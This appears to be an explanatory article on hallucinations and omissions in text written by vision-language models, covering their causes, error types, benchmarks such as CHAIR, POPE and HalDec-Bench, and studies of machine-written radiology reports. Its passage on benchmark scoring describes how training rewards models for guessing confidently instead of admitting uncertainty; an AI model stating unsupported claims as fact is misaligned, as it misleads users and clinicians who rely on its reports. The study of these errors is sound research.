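# Errors and omissions in text written by vision-language models, and their effects on the people and systems that use it

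## What counts as an error, and when an error matters

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, transcribe scanned documents, draft reports on medical scans and describe surroundings to blind users. The text can go wrong in two ways. A hallucination is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. An omission occurs when the text leaves out something that is visible in the image and relevant to how the text will be used.

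A caption is any text a model writes to describe an image, from one phrase to several paragraphs. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a blue mug, one pan and a lit hob, and a VLM captions it "a red mug beside two pans". The red colour and the second pan are hallucinations. The unmentioned hob is an omission, at least for anyone who wants to know whether the kitchen is safe to leave.

### How a model writes a caption

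Most current VLMs have three parts. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model family (Qwen, 2025) is typical. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. A small neural network called the connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, the connector also merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. The language model then writes the text.

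The hand-over is simpler than it sounds. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a vector. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors just take their place in the model's input as if they were tokens too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

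$$\text{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\text{LM}(\text{FLAT}(\text{CONN}(\psi(x)),\phi(\sigma)))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\sigma$ is the user's instruction, $\psi$ is the image encoder, CONN is the connector and $\phi$ turns the instruction into vectors. FLAT joins the two sequences end to end, and LM is the language model.

The language model produces one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token gets picked, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, give the probability of a whole caption as a product over its tokens. With $v$ for the image, $t$ for the instruction and $y_{<k}$ for everything written before token $k$, it reads:

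$$\Pr(y\mid v,t)=\prod_{k}\Pr(y_k\mid y_{<k},v,t)$$

The word "pans" in the kitchen caption depends on the photograph, the instruction and the preceding words, "a red mug beside two". After "two", grammar alone makes "pans" more likely than "pan". The basic procedure does not revise earlier words, so if "red" is wrong, it stays in the caption.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors start in the image encoder. Many VLMs have used CLIP, an encoder trained to match web images with their captions. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models without a language model attached. They paired each image with one correct caption and 27 altered ones, and checked whether the model scored the correct caption highest. The version then most common in VLMs did so for 19.0% of images, compared with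 3.6% expected by chance. The best of the newer CLIP relatives reached 39.6%.

The test is harsh. Most of the altered captions mention an absent object, but some only drop an object from the correct caption, which doesn't make the caption false. Still, the explanation is plausible, because CLIP learned by telling apart captions of very different pictures, which it could do without registering small details. Retraining one CLIP model on altered captions raised its score from 14.3% to 82.5%. But putting a retrained encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM that much of this research uses, raised that model's score on a hallucination test only from 80.2 to 83.2. A better encoder therefore helps, but much of the hallucination remains unexplained.

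The connector can also lose detail. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the connector's output, and took poor reconstruction of a patch as a sign of lost detail. In one photograph taken by a blind or low-vision person, LLaVA answered "18" to "What is the fifth number?", and several of the badly reconstructed patches lay on the part of the picture that held the answer. Across their question-answering tests, heavy loss in the relevant area predicted wrong answers. Their other measure, which is harder to interpret, tracks whether images that resemble one another before the connector still do afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed nearly 90% of these relationships. Yet image search worked better with the connector's output than with the original vectors, so a connector can evidently rearrange information without destroying it.

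Even when the detail reaches the model, learned expectations can override it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and leading VLMs failed to recognise the addition. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on newer models, using 554 pairs of images in which one was ordinary and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

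Of the wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number for that animal or object, so the errors were not random miscounts. The models made this mistake most often when a part such as a leg or a tail was missing, giving the usual count about two times in three, compared with 22 to 36% of the time when the picture had extra parts. Their internal activations partly contained the right evidence, which suggests that the models failed to use it. Telling the models that some images were doctored and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy by just 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8.

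The 49.5% figure comes from counting questions about pictures designed to mislead, so it is weak evidence of how often a caption of an ordinary kitchen is wrong. The expectation is usually right in an ordinary kitchen, but a reader often wants a caption because something might be out of the ordinary.

Training also rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. Suppose the mug stands in shadow and "red" has a 30% chance of being right. Answering "red" earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Because any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining, developers who tune their models to such tests are tuning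 them to guess.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t=0.9$ a wrong answer costs nine points, and the 30% guess at "red" would earn −6 on average. Human raters add to the pressure, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025): they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings pick up the preference.

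This argument about exam questions applies less directly to captions, because a model writing a caption can avoid a guess that an exam question would require. It can write "a mug" without mentioning the colour. Whether it does so presumably depends on how its developers grade captions. If they reward detail, guessing "red" is worth the risk of being wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that errors would appear even if the training text contained none, because writing only valid statements is harder than sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A small experiment shows a similar gap in a VLM. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. In about 10% of cases it answered no. In those cases, the "no"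 usually agreed better than the description with separate object-detection software. Some captions therefore contain hallucinations that the same model would reject if asked.

### Errors late in long captions

Errors are more likely in some parts of a caption than others. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) reported that invented objects tended to come towards the end of the sentence, and that the word "kitchen" often came just before an invented "sink". *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that invented objects also tended to come towards the end of the longer descriptions that large VLMs write.

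In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) split 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into sentence-like claims and checked every mention of an object against the labels for the image. The share of mentions that were hallucinations rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards.

The pattern is slightly different in newer models. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check captions from a range of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. For every model, the first sentence was the least likely to contain an error. Errors were most frequent in sentences two to four and became rarer again after the sixth. This is probably compatible with Han and colleagues' finding. Long captions tend to close with a remark about the general mood, and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level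 Early Intervention* (2025) found that mentions of both real and invented objects become less frequent in roughly the last tenth of the text. Saito and colleagues count a closing line about a cosy atmosphere as a correct sentence, while Han and colleagues count only object mentions and so leave it out. Errors are most likely in the detailed part after the opening, for as long as the caption keeps introducing new objects.

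The 2023 explanation for this was that early mistakes accumulate and lead to more errors in the rest of the text. Later work looked at attention, the set of weights that govern how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that attention to the image declines as the text gets longer, and that hallucinated tokens cluster where it is low. In LLaVA-1.5 captions, according to *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), about 28% of the object words with the least attention to the image were hallucinations, compared with 9 to 12% of those with more. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also found that hallucinated objects draw more heavily on the words the model has already written.

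Those findings are all correlations, but Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the text, which is evidence against length itself being the cause. It seems more likely that the model runs out of things it can recognise and keeps writing anyway, although the test covered only older models.

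Difficulty also plays a part, since captions leave the finer details until later (*Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, 2024). In an example from the same study, a model's own earlier use of "several" inflated its later count of objects, which dropped to four when the earlier text was hidden. So asking for five sentences about the kitchen photograph instead of one might well bring in the hob, but it might also bring in a kettle.

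### The types of error

Researchers sort hallucinations by what the false statement is about. Six types cover most cases. (For the misread text, suppose the mug has the word TEA on it.)

| Type | What the text gets wrong | Example from the kitchen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Names a thing that is not there | "a kettle" |
| Attribute | Gives a thing the wrong colour, size or state | "a red mug" |
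| Number | Gives the wrong count | "two pans" |
| Relation | Misstates how things stand to one another | "a mug inside a pan" |
| Misread text | Reports writing incorrectly | "a mug marked TEN" |
| Unsupported inference | Adds something the image cannot settle | "someone is making breakfast" |

Studies classify errors differently. Saito and colleagues use eight error types, with separate labels for location and orientation, and they distinguish calling a dog a cat from describing a bird in an empty sky. Sun and colleagues classify mistakes about counts and spatial relations as attribute errors. A percentage for "attribute errors" in one study may therefore cover different mistakes from the same label in another. In the captions that Saito and colleagues collected, attribute errors were the most common type for many models. Overall error rates ranged from 6.5% of sentences for GPT-5 to 26.6%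 for ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023.

Unsupported inferences are the hardest type to classify. Saito and colleagues let their annotators mark a sentence "unknown" when the image could not show whether it was true, such as a remark about a smell, and left those sentences out of the count. They would count as hallucinations under the definition given above.

Omissions get less attention than hallucinations, as Sun and colleagues note. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, treat a missing key detail as a form of hallucination. The two are better kept apart because they are found in different ways. A checker finds a hallucination by comparing each statement with the image. To find an omission, the checker first needs a list of what the text should have mentioned, which depends on what the text is for.

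Rawte and colleagues also give each type of error a fixed severity. They rate a wrong guess about the place or who is in the picture as "alarming", and wrong counts and misread text as "low". A low rating seems fair for the extra pan but much less fair for a misread dose on a medicine bottle.

### Caption precision and caption recall

Two measures separate false statements from omissions. Caption precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the image, and caption recall is the share of the image's relevant content that the caption states.

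"A red mug beside two pans" makes five statements: there is a mug, it is red, there is at least one pan, there are two of them, and the mug is beside them. Three are true, if "beside" is true of the one real pan, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6. For recall, suppose the relevant content is seven facts: there is a mug, it is blue, there is a pan, there is only one, the mug is beside it, there is a hob, and the hob is lit. The caption states three of these, so recall is 3/7, or about 0.43. Another checker might split the sentence differently and get other figures, so the results of studies that report these measures depend on the way of splitting they choose.

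Recall varies even more with the purpose. A shop listing the mug needs to know that it is a mug and that it is blue. The caption supplies one of these two facts, so recall is one half. A safety monitor needs to know whether the hob is lit, which the caption omits, so recall is zero.

A model can raise its precision by writing less, but a caption such as "a mug" can be entirely true and nearly useless. Han and colleagues' method raises precision partly by cutting a caption off at the first claim that the image does not sufficiently support. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with at least one invented object from 21.9% to 10.9%. Caption quality did not fall when measured by comparison with captions written by people. But those reference captions are single sentences, so the comparison is a poor measure of detail lost from the later part of a long caption. Any claim of fewer hallucinations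 should therefore come with a measure of recall.

### When an error changes a decision

*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a Los Alamos National Laboratory news release on the Hoang-Xuan paper, lists medical imaging and engineering diagrams among the settings where unsupported claims about an image "could affect downstream decisions". The word "could" is important because an unsupported claim may not affect any decision. A downstream decision is the answer, label, search result, diagnosis or action that a person or system produces with the help of the text. That person or system is the consumer of the text.

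Which errors in the kitchen caption matter depends on the system using it. A product search files the photograph under red because the caption says "red mug", so a shopper searching for a blue mug never sees it. The missing hob doesn't affect the search, but it does affect a safety monitor that uses captions to detect unattended flames. Because the caption doesn't mention the hob, the monitor raises no alarm and the hob stays lit. The mug's colour makes no difference to the monitor. The error about the second pan affects neither system, although an error count would score it the same as the wrong colour.

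For an error to change a decision, three conditions have to hold:

- The decision depends on the content that is wrong or missing.
- The consumer has no better source for that content, such as the image itself.
- Nobody catches the error in time.

Some invented numbers show how quickly these conditions thin out the harm. Suppose that half of all caption errors concern something the decision depends on. In a tenth of those cases the consumer has no better source, and half of the errors that remain go uncaught. Then

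$$0.5\times0.1\times0.5=0.025$$

and 25 errors in every 1,000 change a decision. Each factor is a share of the cases that got through the one before, so the multiplication does not require the conditions to be independent.

If the consumer is instead a blind person alone in the kitchen, they have no other view of the photograph, so the second factor rises to 1. This also makes the error harder to catch, so the third might rise to 0.9. The product is then 0.45, eighteen times as high, with the same model and the same captions. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an error count cannot replace a measure of harm, since it includes only the number of errors and none of the three factors.

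The people and systems that use VLM-written text differ most in what other information they have. A language model that answers questions from captions alone never receives the image. A VLM that receives both the image and a text can check one against the other, though it may follow the text anyway. A radiologist reading a drafted report also has the scan on the screen. A shopper searching for a blue mug can see that a red one was listed by mistake and scroll past it, but cannot notice a blue mug missing from the results. A model trained on a huge number of generated captions is hardly affected by one wrong colour, but it may learn a mistake that recurs across the whole collection.

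The radiologist would be the safest consumer on this list if people always used the evidence in front of them, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. This bias weakens the second condition as a safeguard, because readers may not consult the better source they have. It also makes the third condition easier to meet, because a reader who trusts the draft checks it less closely. Automation bias can lead readers to miss omissions as well as accept hallucinations. Omissions are harder to catch because the doctor has to look for a finding that the draft doesn't mention, whereas a false statement can be compared with the scan.

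## Human-checked counts of errors in captions and radiology reports

Counting the errors in a caption takes a record of what the picture shows. In 2018 the cheapest such record was MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined every object belonging to one of 80 common types. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* turned it into a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a score per object and a score per caption:

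$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program counts the errors by matching words. It uses a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule to keep "hot dog" from counting as a dog. It treats an object as present if the object is among those outlined in the photograph or is mentioned in one of the captions people wrote for it. Both sources are needed because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what the photograph shows.

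The captioning models of 2018, which predate VLMs built on large language models, invented an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions. CHAIR also revealed a weakness in the scores developers then used, which were higher for captions that resembled human-written ones. One model's caption for a photograph of a woman on the phone described her sitting on a bench that wasn't there. It scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a popular resemblance score, while another model's caption without the bench scored 0.54. Training a model called TopDown to do better on CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

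CHAIR misses many errors, though. It counts only invented objects, so it would not flag a wrong colour or a wrong count in "a red mug beside two pans". It would also miss an invented kettle, since kettles are not among the 80 types. The paper excludes omissions on the grounds that a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to early VLMs and found that the scores varied widely with the prompt's wording. LLaVA invented an object in 32.7% of captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". The researchers took this as a sign that CHAIR is unstable, which seems only partly right. The second prompt's captions were longer, averaging 91 words instead of 64, but they were also worse, since the share of mentioned objects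 that were invented rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Still, a CHAIR score means little without the prompt and the caption length.

Their replacement, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses yes/no questions instead of captions, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects. In POPE's three versions, these objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. For a photograph of a kitchen without a sink, the last version might include a question about a sink. Some early VLMs did barely better than chance even on the random version. LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions and got 54% right.

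POPE doesn't test colours, counts or positions. A model could also do well on POPE and still describe absent objects in its captions, because models sometimes answer "no" when asked whether an object they have just described is present, as Sun and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5.

POPE also contains MSCOCO's labeling errors. *RePOPE* (2025) relabels the same images and reports that the errors are more common in some parts of the test than in others. The corrected labels noticeably change the models' ranking.

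Wrong labels do more damage as models improve, because real errors get rarer while the wrong labels stay. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines the picture more closely for the others. Under the original labels, 234 of its single-look answers on POPE were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those are right and 41 are discarded as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. The system gives a single-look answer only when that answer seems reliable, so the share of false alarms among all POPE errors may be lower. But a lead of a point or two on POPE is now weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than another.

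### The labelled captions in HalDec-Bench

A person who reads the whole caption next to the picture can catch a wrong colour as easily as a mention of a sink that isn't there. This checking is expensive, but Saito and colleagues did it on an unusually large scale for HalDec-Bench, released in March 2026. They sorted pictures from MSCOCO and a large web collection into 50 groups by appearance and took 40 from each, so that the set would include illustrations and pictures of text as well as ordinary photographs.

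Ten VLMs then described the pictures, each time in response to one of five prompts picked at random. The simplest was "Describe this image in detail", and two of the others told the model to include only what it could determine with confidence or verify from the picture. The error rates therefore come from models that had often been told not to guess.

Annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and a single wrong detail made a sentence incorrect. Five annotators began with a trial of 100 images, and only those whose work satisfied the researchers continued. The researchers inspected every batch of about 200 images and sent back any batch that fell short. Annotators then voted on the labels, and the votes of those who had proved reliable carried more weight. The researchers reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators called incorrect. For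 the models Gemma-3 and Qwen 2.5, a single vetted annotator labelled the sentences. In a final check of 539 sentences, the researchers judged 97% of the labels to be right.

The finished set has about 104,300 labelled sentences, of which 16,800 are wrong. About 11,200 of the sentences are descriptions that an image generator used to make pictures, so when one is labelled wrong, the error is in the picture. The other 93,180 sentences are captions, and 15.0% of them are wrong. Even that average is not very informative, because older and wordier models wrote most of the sentences.

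| Captioning model | Release year | Sentences checked | Sentences per caption | Wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2,228 | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2025 | 2,483 | 5.0 | 7.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 2024 | 2,600 | 5.2 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 12,790 | 6.4 | 8.2% |
| CogVLM2 | 2024 | 7,372 | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 2025 | 2,337 | 4.7 | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2 (7B) | 2024 | 15,790 | 7.9 | 11.2% |
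| Llama-4 Scout | 2025 | 14,800 | 7.4 | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2024 | 15,170 | 6.9 | 19.1% |
| ShareGPT | 2023 | 17,610 | 8.8 | 26.6% |

ShareGPT's rate is about four times GPT-5's. The order at the top of the table is less certain, because GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro captioned only about 500 pictures each, and if 3% of the labels are wrong, a gap of 1.1 points between two models could easily be noise. The paper's main text also gives Gemini-3-Pro a rate of 6.5%, but the counts in its appendix work out at 7.6%. Newer models are not always more accurate. Llama-4 did much worse than GPT-4o, which is a year older. The newest model in the table dates from November 2025, so current models may well do better.

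The table covers only precision, and GPT-5 wrote about half as many sentences per picture as ShareGPT. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 0.3 wrong and 4.2 correct sentences per caption for GPT-5, and 2.3 wrong and 6.5 correct for ShareGPT. ShareGPT may have reported more of what was in the pictures, or it may have padded its captions with harmless remarks. The data can't show which, because nobody labelled what the captions left out.

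Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models, and misread text was the rarest, with nearly 500 cases. That low count doesn't show that the models read well, because most captions quote no writing, and pictures of text were among those with the highest share of wrong sentences. Many of the errors are small. For example, annotators objected to a GPT-4o caption that said two people in fancy dress were looking in the same direction.

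### From wrong sentences to flawed captions

Someone who relies on a whole caption wants to know how likely it is to contain any error at all. If each sentence is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, a caption of $n$ sentences contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For ten sentences at GPT-5's rate, that is

$$1-0.935^{10}\approx0.49$$

so about half of such captions would contain an error. GPT-5's own captions were shorter, and at 4.5 sentences the formula gives 26%. Length matters enough to change the order of the models. GPT-4o has a slightly lower error rate per sentence than CogVLM2, but its captions are longer, so the formula predicts an error in 42% of GPT-4o's captions and only 28% of CogVLM2's.

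Errors in different sentences are not independent, however. The models made more errors on illustrations and pictures of text than on buildings and scenery. Errors can also cluster within a caption. When Llama-4 described a photograph of a cat behind a bicycle wheel, the annotators marked a misread name on the bicycle's fork and, in the next sentence, a second wheel that wasn't there.

When errors cluster in the hard pictures, fewer captions contain one, because several wrong sentences land in the same caption. Suppose that half of all pictures are easy, with 2% of sentences wrong, and half are hard, with 11% wrong. The average is still 6.5%, but the share of ten-sentence captions with an error falls to

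$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.98^{10}+0.89^{10}\right)\approx0.44$$

Differences in error rate between early and late sentences have a slight opposite effect. If five of the ten sentences had an error rate of 3% and the other five a rate of 10%, the share would be 49.3% instead of 48.9%.

However the errors are distributed, a ten-sentence caption with 6.5% of sentences wrong contains 0.65 wrong sentences on average. The share of captions with at least one error could range from 6.5%, if every sentence in the faulty captions were wrong, to 65%, if no caption had more than one wrong sentence. The 49% is a reasonable guess within that range and is probably a little high.

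### When annotators disagree

These figures also depend on what annotators count as an error. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three people mark the exact words that were wrong in each of 18,400 answers from five VLMs, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. In one example, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked four separate passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer, so the same text could be counted as having four errors, two or one. HalDec-Bench partly avoids this problem because its main labels record only whether a sentence contains an error.

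The two projects also define errors differently. If a picture can't show whether a claim is true, Mickus and colleagues count the claim as a hallucination, whereas HalDec-Bench sets the sentence aside as unknown. Mickus and colleagues don't count statements hedged with phrases such as "it looks like" as errors, so a model could lower its error count by hedging more. Neither project counts omissions.

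The study's annotators agreed least about a random sample of the models' answers and most about false answers that people had written for the study, presumably because people who set out to write a false statement make it plainly false, while models' errors are often debatable. The study is a poor guide to how often ordinary captions contain errors, because its questions and pictures come from collections of hard cases, including some questions about things that aren't in the picture.

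### Chest X-ray reports from an emergency department

Omissions are easier to count in radiology because a CT scan of the same patient can show findings that the X-ray report might have mentioned. In an early study of machine-written reports, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) tested an AI model on 500 chest X-rays. Emergency physicians rated its reports about as accurate as those of radiologists.

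Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, ran a larger comparison with five medical VLMs. The 478 patients had come to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Each model wrote a report from the X-ray alone, without the patient's history or earlier images. Three chest radiologists then rated the five machine-written reports and the original for each patient. They saw the X-ray but did not know who or what had written each report.

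The raters used RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to review one another's work. It classifies misses as understandable or unacceptable, and as clinically significant or not. The percentages below are out of about 1,430 ratings per source.

| Source of the report | Hallucination (narrow sense) | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Any clinically significant miss | Acceptable as is or with minor revision |
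|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% |

Lim and colleagues' hallucination rates count only content that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, patient history or a measurement. For a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort, MedVersa's report described a collapsed lung that he didn't have, and Lingshu's compared his X-ray with an earlier one, although Lingshu had received only one image. The study counts the comparison as a hallucination and the collapsed lung as a false positive, though both are hallucinations in the usual sense of the word. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% therefore doesn't mean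 that its reports were almost free of false findings.

The models also rank differently on the narrow count than in the clinical ratings. MAIRA-2 had the most hallucinations, but Lingshu's reports contained unacceptable misses far more often. Clear language doesn't indicate a good report either. The raters found the language clear in 88.0% of their ratings of Lingshu's reports, but in only 78.1% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports.

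Several factors may explain why the radiologists' own results look surprisingly poor. Their reports had a median length of five words, compared with 275 for MedGemma, which left little room for secondary findings. From March 2024, a nationwide strike by junior doctors left senior radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Their rate of unacceptable, clinically significant misses was 15.8%, compared with 13.3% for the reports from before the strike, which residents mostly wrote. However, some of the radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished the report, which would have improved their results.

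AIRead outperformed the radiologists on both measures of clinical disagreement and on acceptability. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. The blind ratings offer some protection against bias, but the result comes from one hospital, and people with no stake in the product need to repeat the study.

### General-purpose models on single scans

von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, found far higher hallucination rates, because they counted false findings and tested mostly general-purpose models. They chose 180 cases, 60 each of X-ray, CT and MRI, and picked the one image from each case that showed the problem most clearly. Seven models, which the researchers used between December 2024 and March 2025, had to name the most likely diagnosis, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age,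 sex and complaint. Two radiologists checked the answers for findings that were absent from the image, and for mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body.

Of the 2,520 answers, 74.4% contained at least one hallucination, and 17.3% gave the right diagnosis. Hallucination rates ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI, with ChatGPT-4o at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 78.3%. Nearly all of the hallucinations were invented findings. In one example, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture in a normal spine. Errors such as mistaking a knee for an elbow occurred in 4.6% of answers.

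Asking for a diagnosis probably encouraged the models to invent findings, since a model that gives a wrong diagnosis has to describe something that supports it. For Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o, the radiologists judged that the described findings fitted the stated diagnosis in about 95% of cases, whether or not those findings were in the image. An invented finding that fits the diagnosis is harder to spot than one that contradicts it.

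Adding the patient's details to the prompt cut the hallucination rate from 81.4% to 67.4% and raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. This doesn't show that the models read the scans any better, because their explanations often relied on the patient's symptoms and age, and a good guess from those would also raise accuracy.

These models are now nearly two years old. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a later result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% on a radiology board examination with many images, compared with an average of 72.9% for human candidates. They warn that the examination's structured questions are easier than open-ended reading. The score may therefore overstate the improvement, but newer models may no longer invent findings in three answers out of four.

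### Missed findings and invented findings

Lim and colleagues also compared the X-ray reports with the CT scans, which makes it possible to count misses and inventions separately. The table shows both for the two most common findings, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and lung opacity (a whitened area of lung, as in pneumonia).

| Source of the report | Effusions missed, of 202 | Effusions invented, of 276 patients without one | Opacities missed, of 257 | Opacities invented, of 221 patients without one |
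|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 115 | 7 | 101 | 33 |
| AIRead | 64 | 22 | 57 | 65 |
| MedGemma | 57 | 69 | 60 | 116 |
| Lingshu | 159 | 27 | 215 | 24 |
| MedVersa | 105 | 8 | 156 | 29 |
| MAIRA-2 | 114 | 24 | 125 | 38 |

The radiologists reported 94 effusions, of which 87 were real, so their precision was 93%. Those 87 were 43% of all real effusions, which was their recall. MedGemma reported 214 effusions, of which 145 were real, giving it a precision of 68% and a recall of 72%. A doctor who uses the report to decide who needs further tests might prefer MedGemma's, while one who acts on every reported finding would do better with the radiologists'.

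Lingshu missed more effusions than the radiologists did and reported more that were not there. It also missed all nine cases of collapsed lung in the study, while the radiologists and AIRead each found seven.

Some of these misses are not really omissions, because a CT scan shows things that an X-ray cannot. All five models and the radiologists missed all ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs), but the X-rays may not have shown them. The table may also overstate how many findings MedGemma invented. MedGemma tends to list possibilities, and it described one area of compressed lung as a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. CheXGPT, the language model that extracted the findings from the reports, may have counted each possibility as a finding.

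A larger set of ratings also shows more missed findings than false ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) summarises a 2025 chest X-ray study by Hong and colleagues, with 8,580 ratings of AI reports and 8,580 of radiologists' reports. Raters identified a missed finding in 1,584 ratings of the AI reports (18.5%) and 1,527 of the radiologists' (17.8%). They identified a false finding in 971 ratings of the AI reports (11.3%) and 831 of the radiologists' (9.7%). These counts come from the review's summary table, where they match the percentages. The review's main text gives 1,527 as the number of false findings in the AI reports, which must be a mistake.

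The AI reports drew 17% more ratings with a false finding than the radiologists' reports did, and 4% more with a missed finding. Missed findings were more common than false ones in both sets of reports, so a check for false findings alone would overlook the more common error. The 8,580 ratings do not represent 8,580 separate patients, because several readers rated the same reports. The small difference in missed findings could easily be chance.

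Few studies go this far. Of the 101 studies in the review, 36 reported any outcome of clinical interest, such as errors, expert ratings or reporting time, and the reviewers judged none of the 101 to be at low risk of bias. Many of the others compared the wording of machine-written reports with that of reference reports, the same method by which the caption with the invented bench scored well.

Even the better studies evaluate only the text. Lim and colleagues' raters judged whether a miss was clinically significant by what it could lead to, and the study didn't follow the patients or the doctors who might have used the reports. All 478 patients had a CT scan on the same day, so their doctors could have learned of a missed effusion from the scan. The same miss could have done real harm if the hospital had sent a patient home based on the X-ray report alone, but it would have received the same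 rating.

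## Tests of automatic error checking

An error in a caption does no harm if somebody catches it before anyone relies on the text, but paying people to check captions costs money. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an annotation company 12 yuan (under two dollars) per caption, or 17 if the caption contained errors, for *DetailVerifyBench*, a test of long captions. Checking millions of captions by hand would be too expensive at that price, so researchers have built detectors, models that look for hallucinations in text that a model has written about an image.

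### How detectors work

The most direct method is to show a second VLM the image and one sentence of the caption, and ask how well they match. In the HalDec-Bench tests by Saito and colleagues, the second VLM scored each sentence from 0 to 100. The user then chooses a cut-off and treats every sentence that scores below it as suspect.

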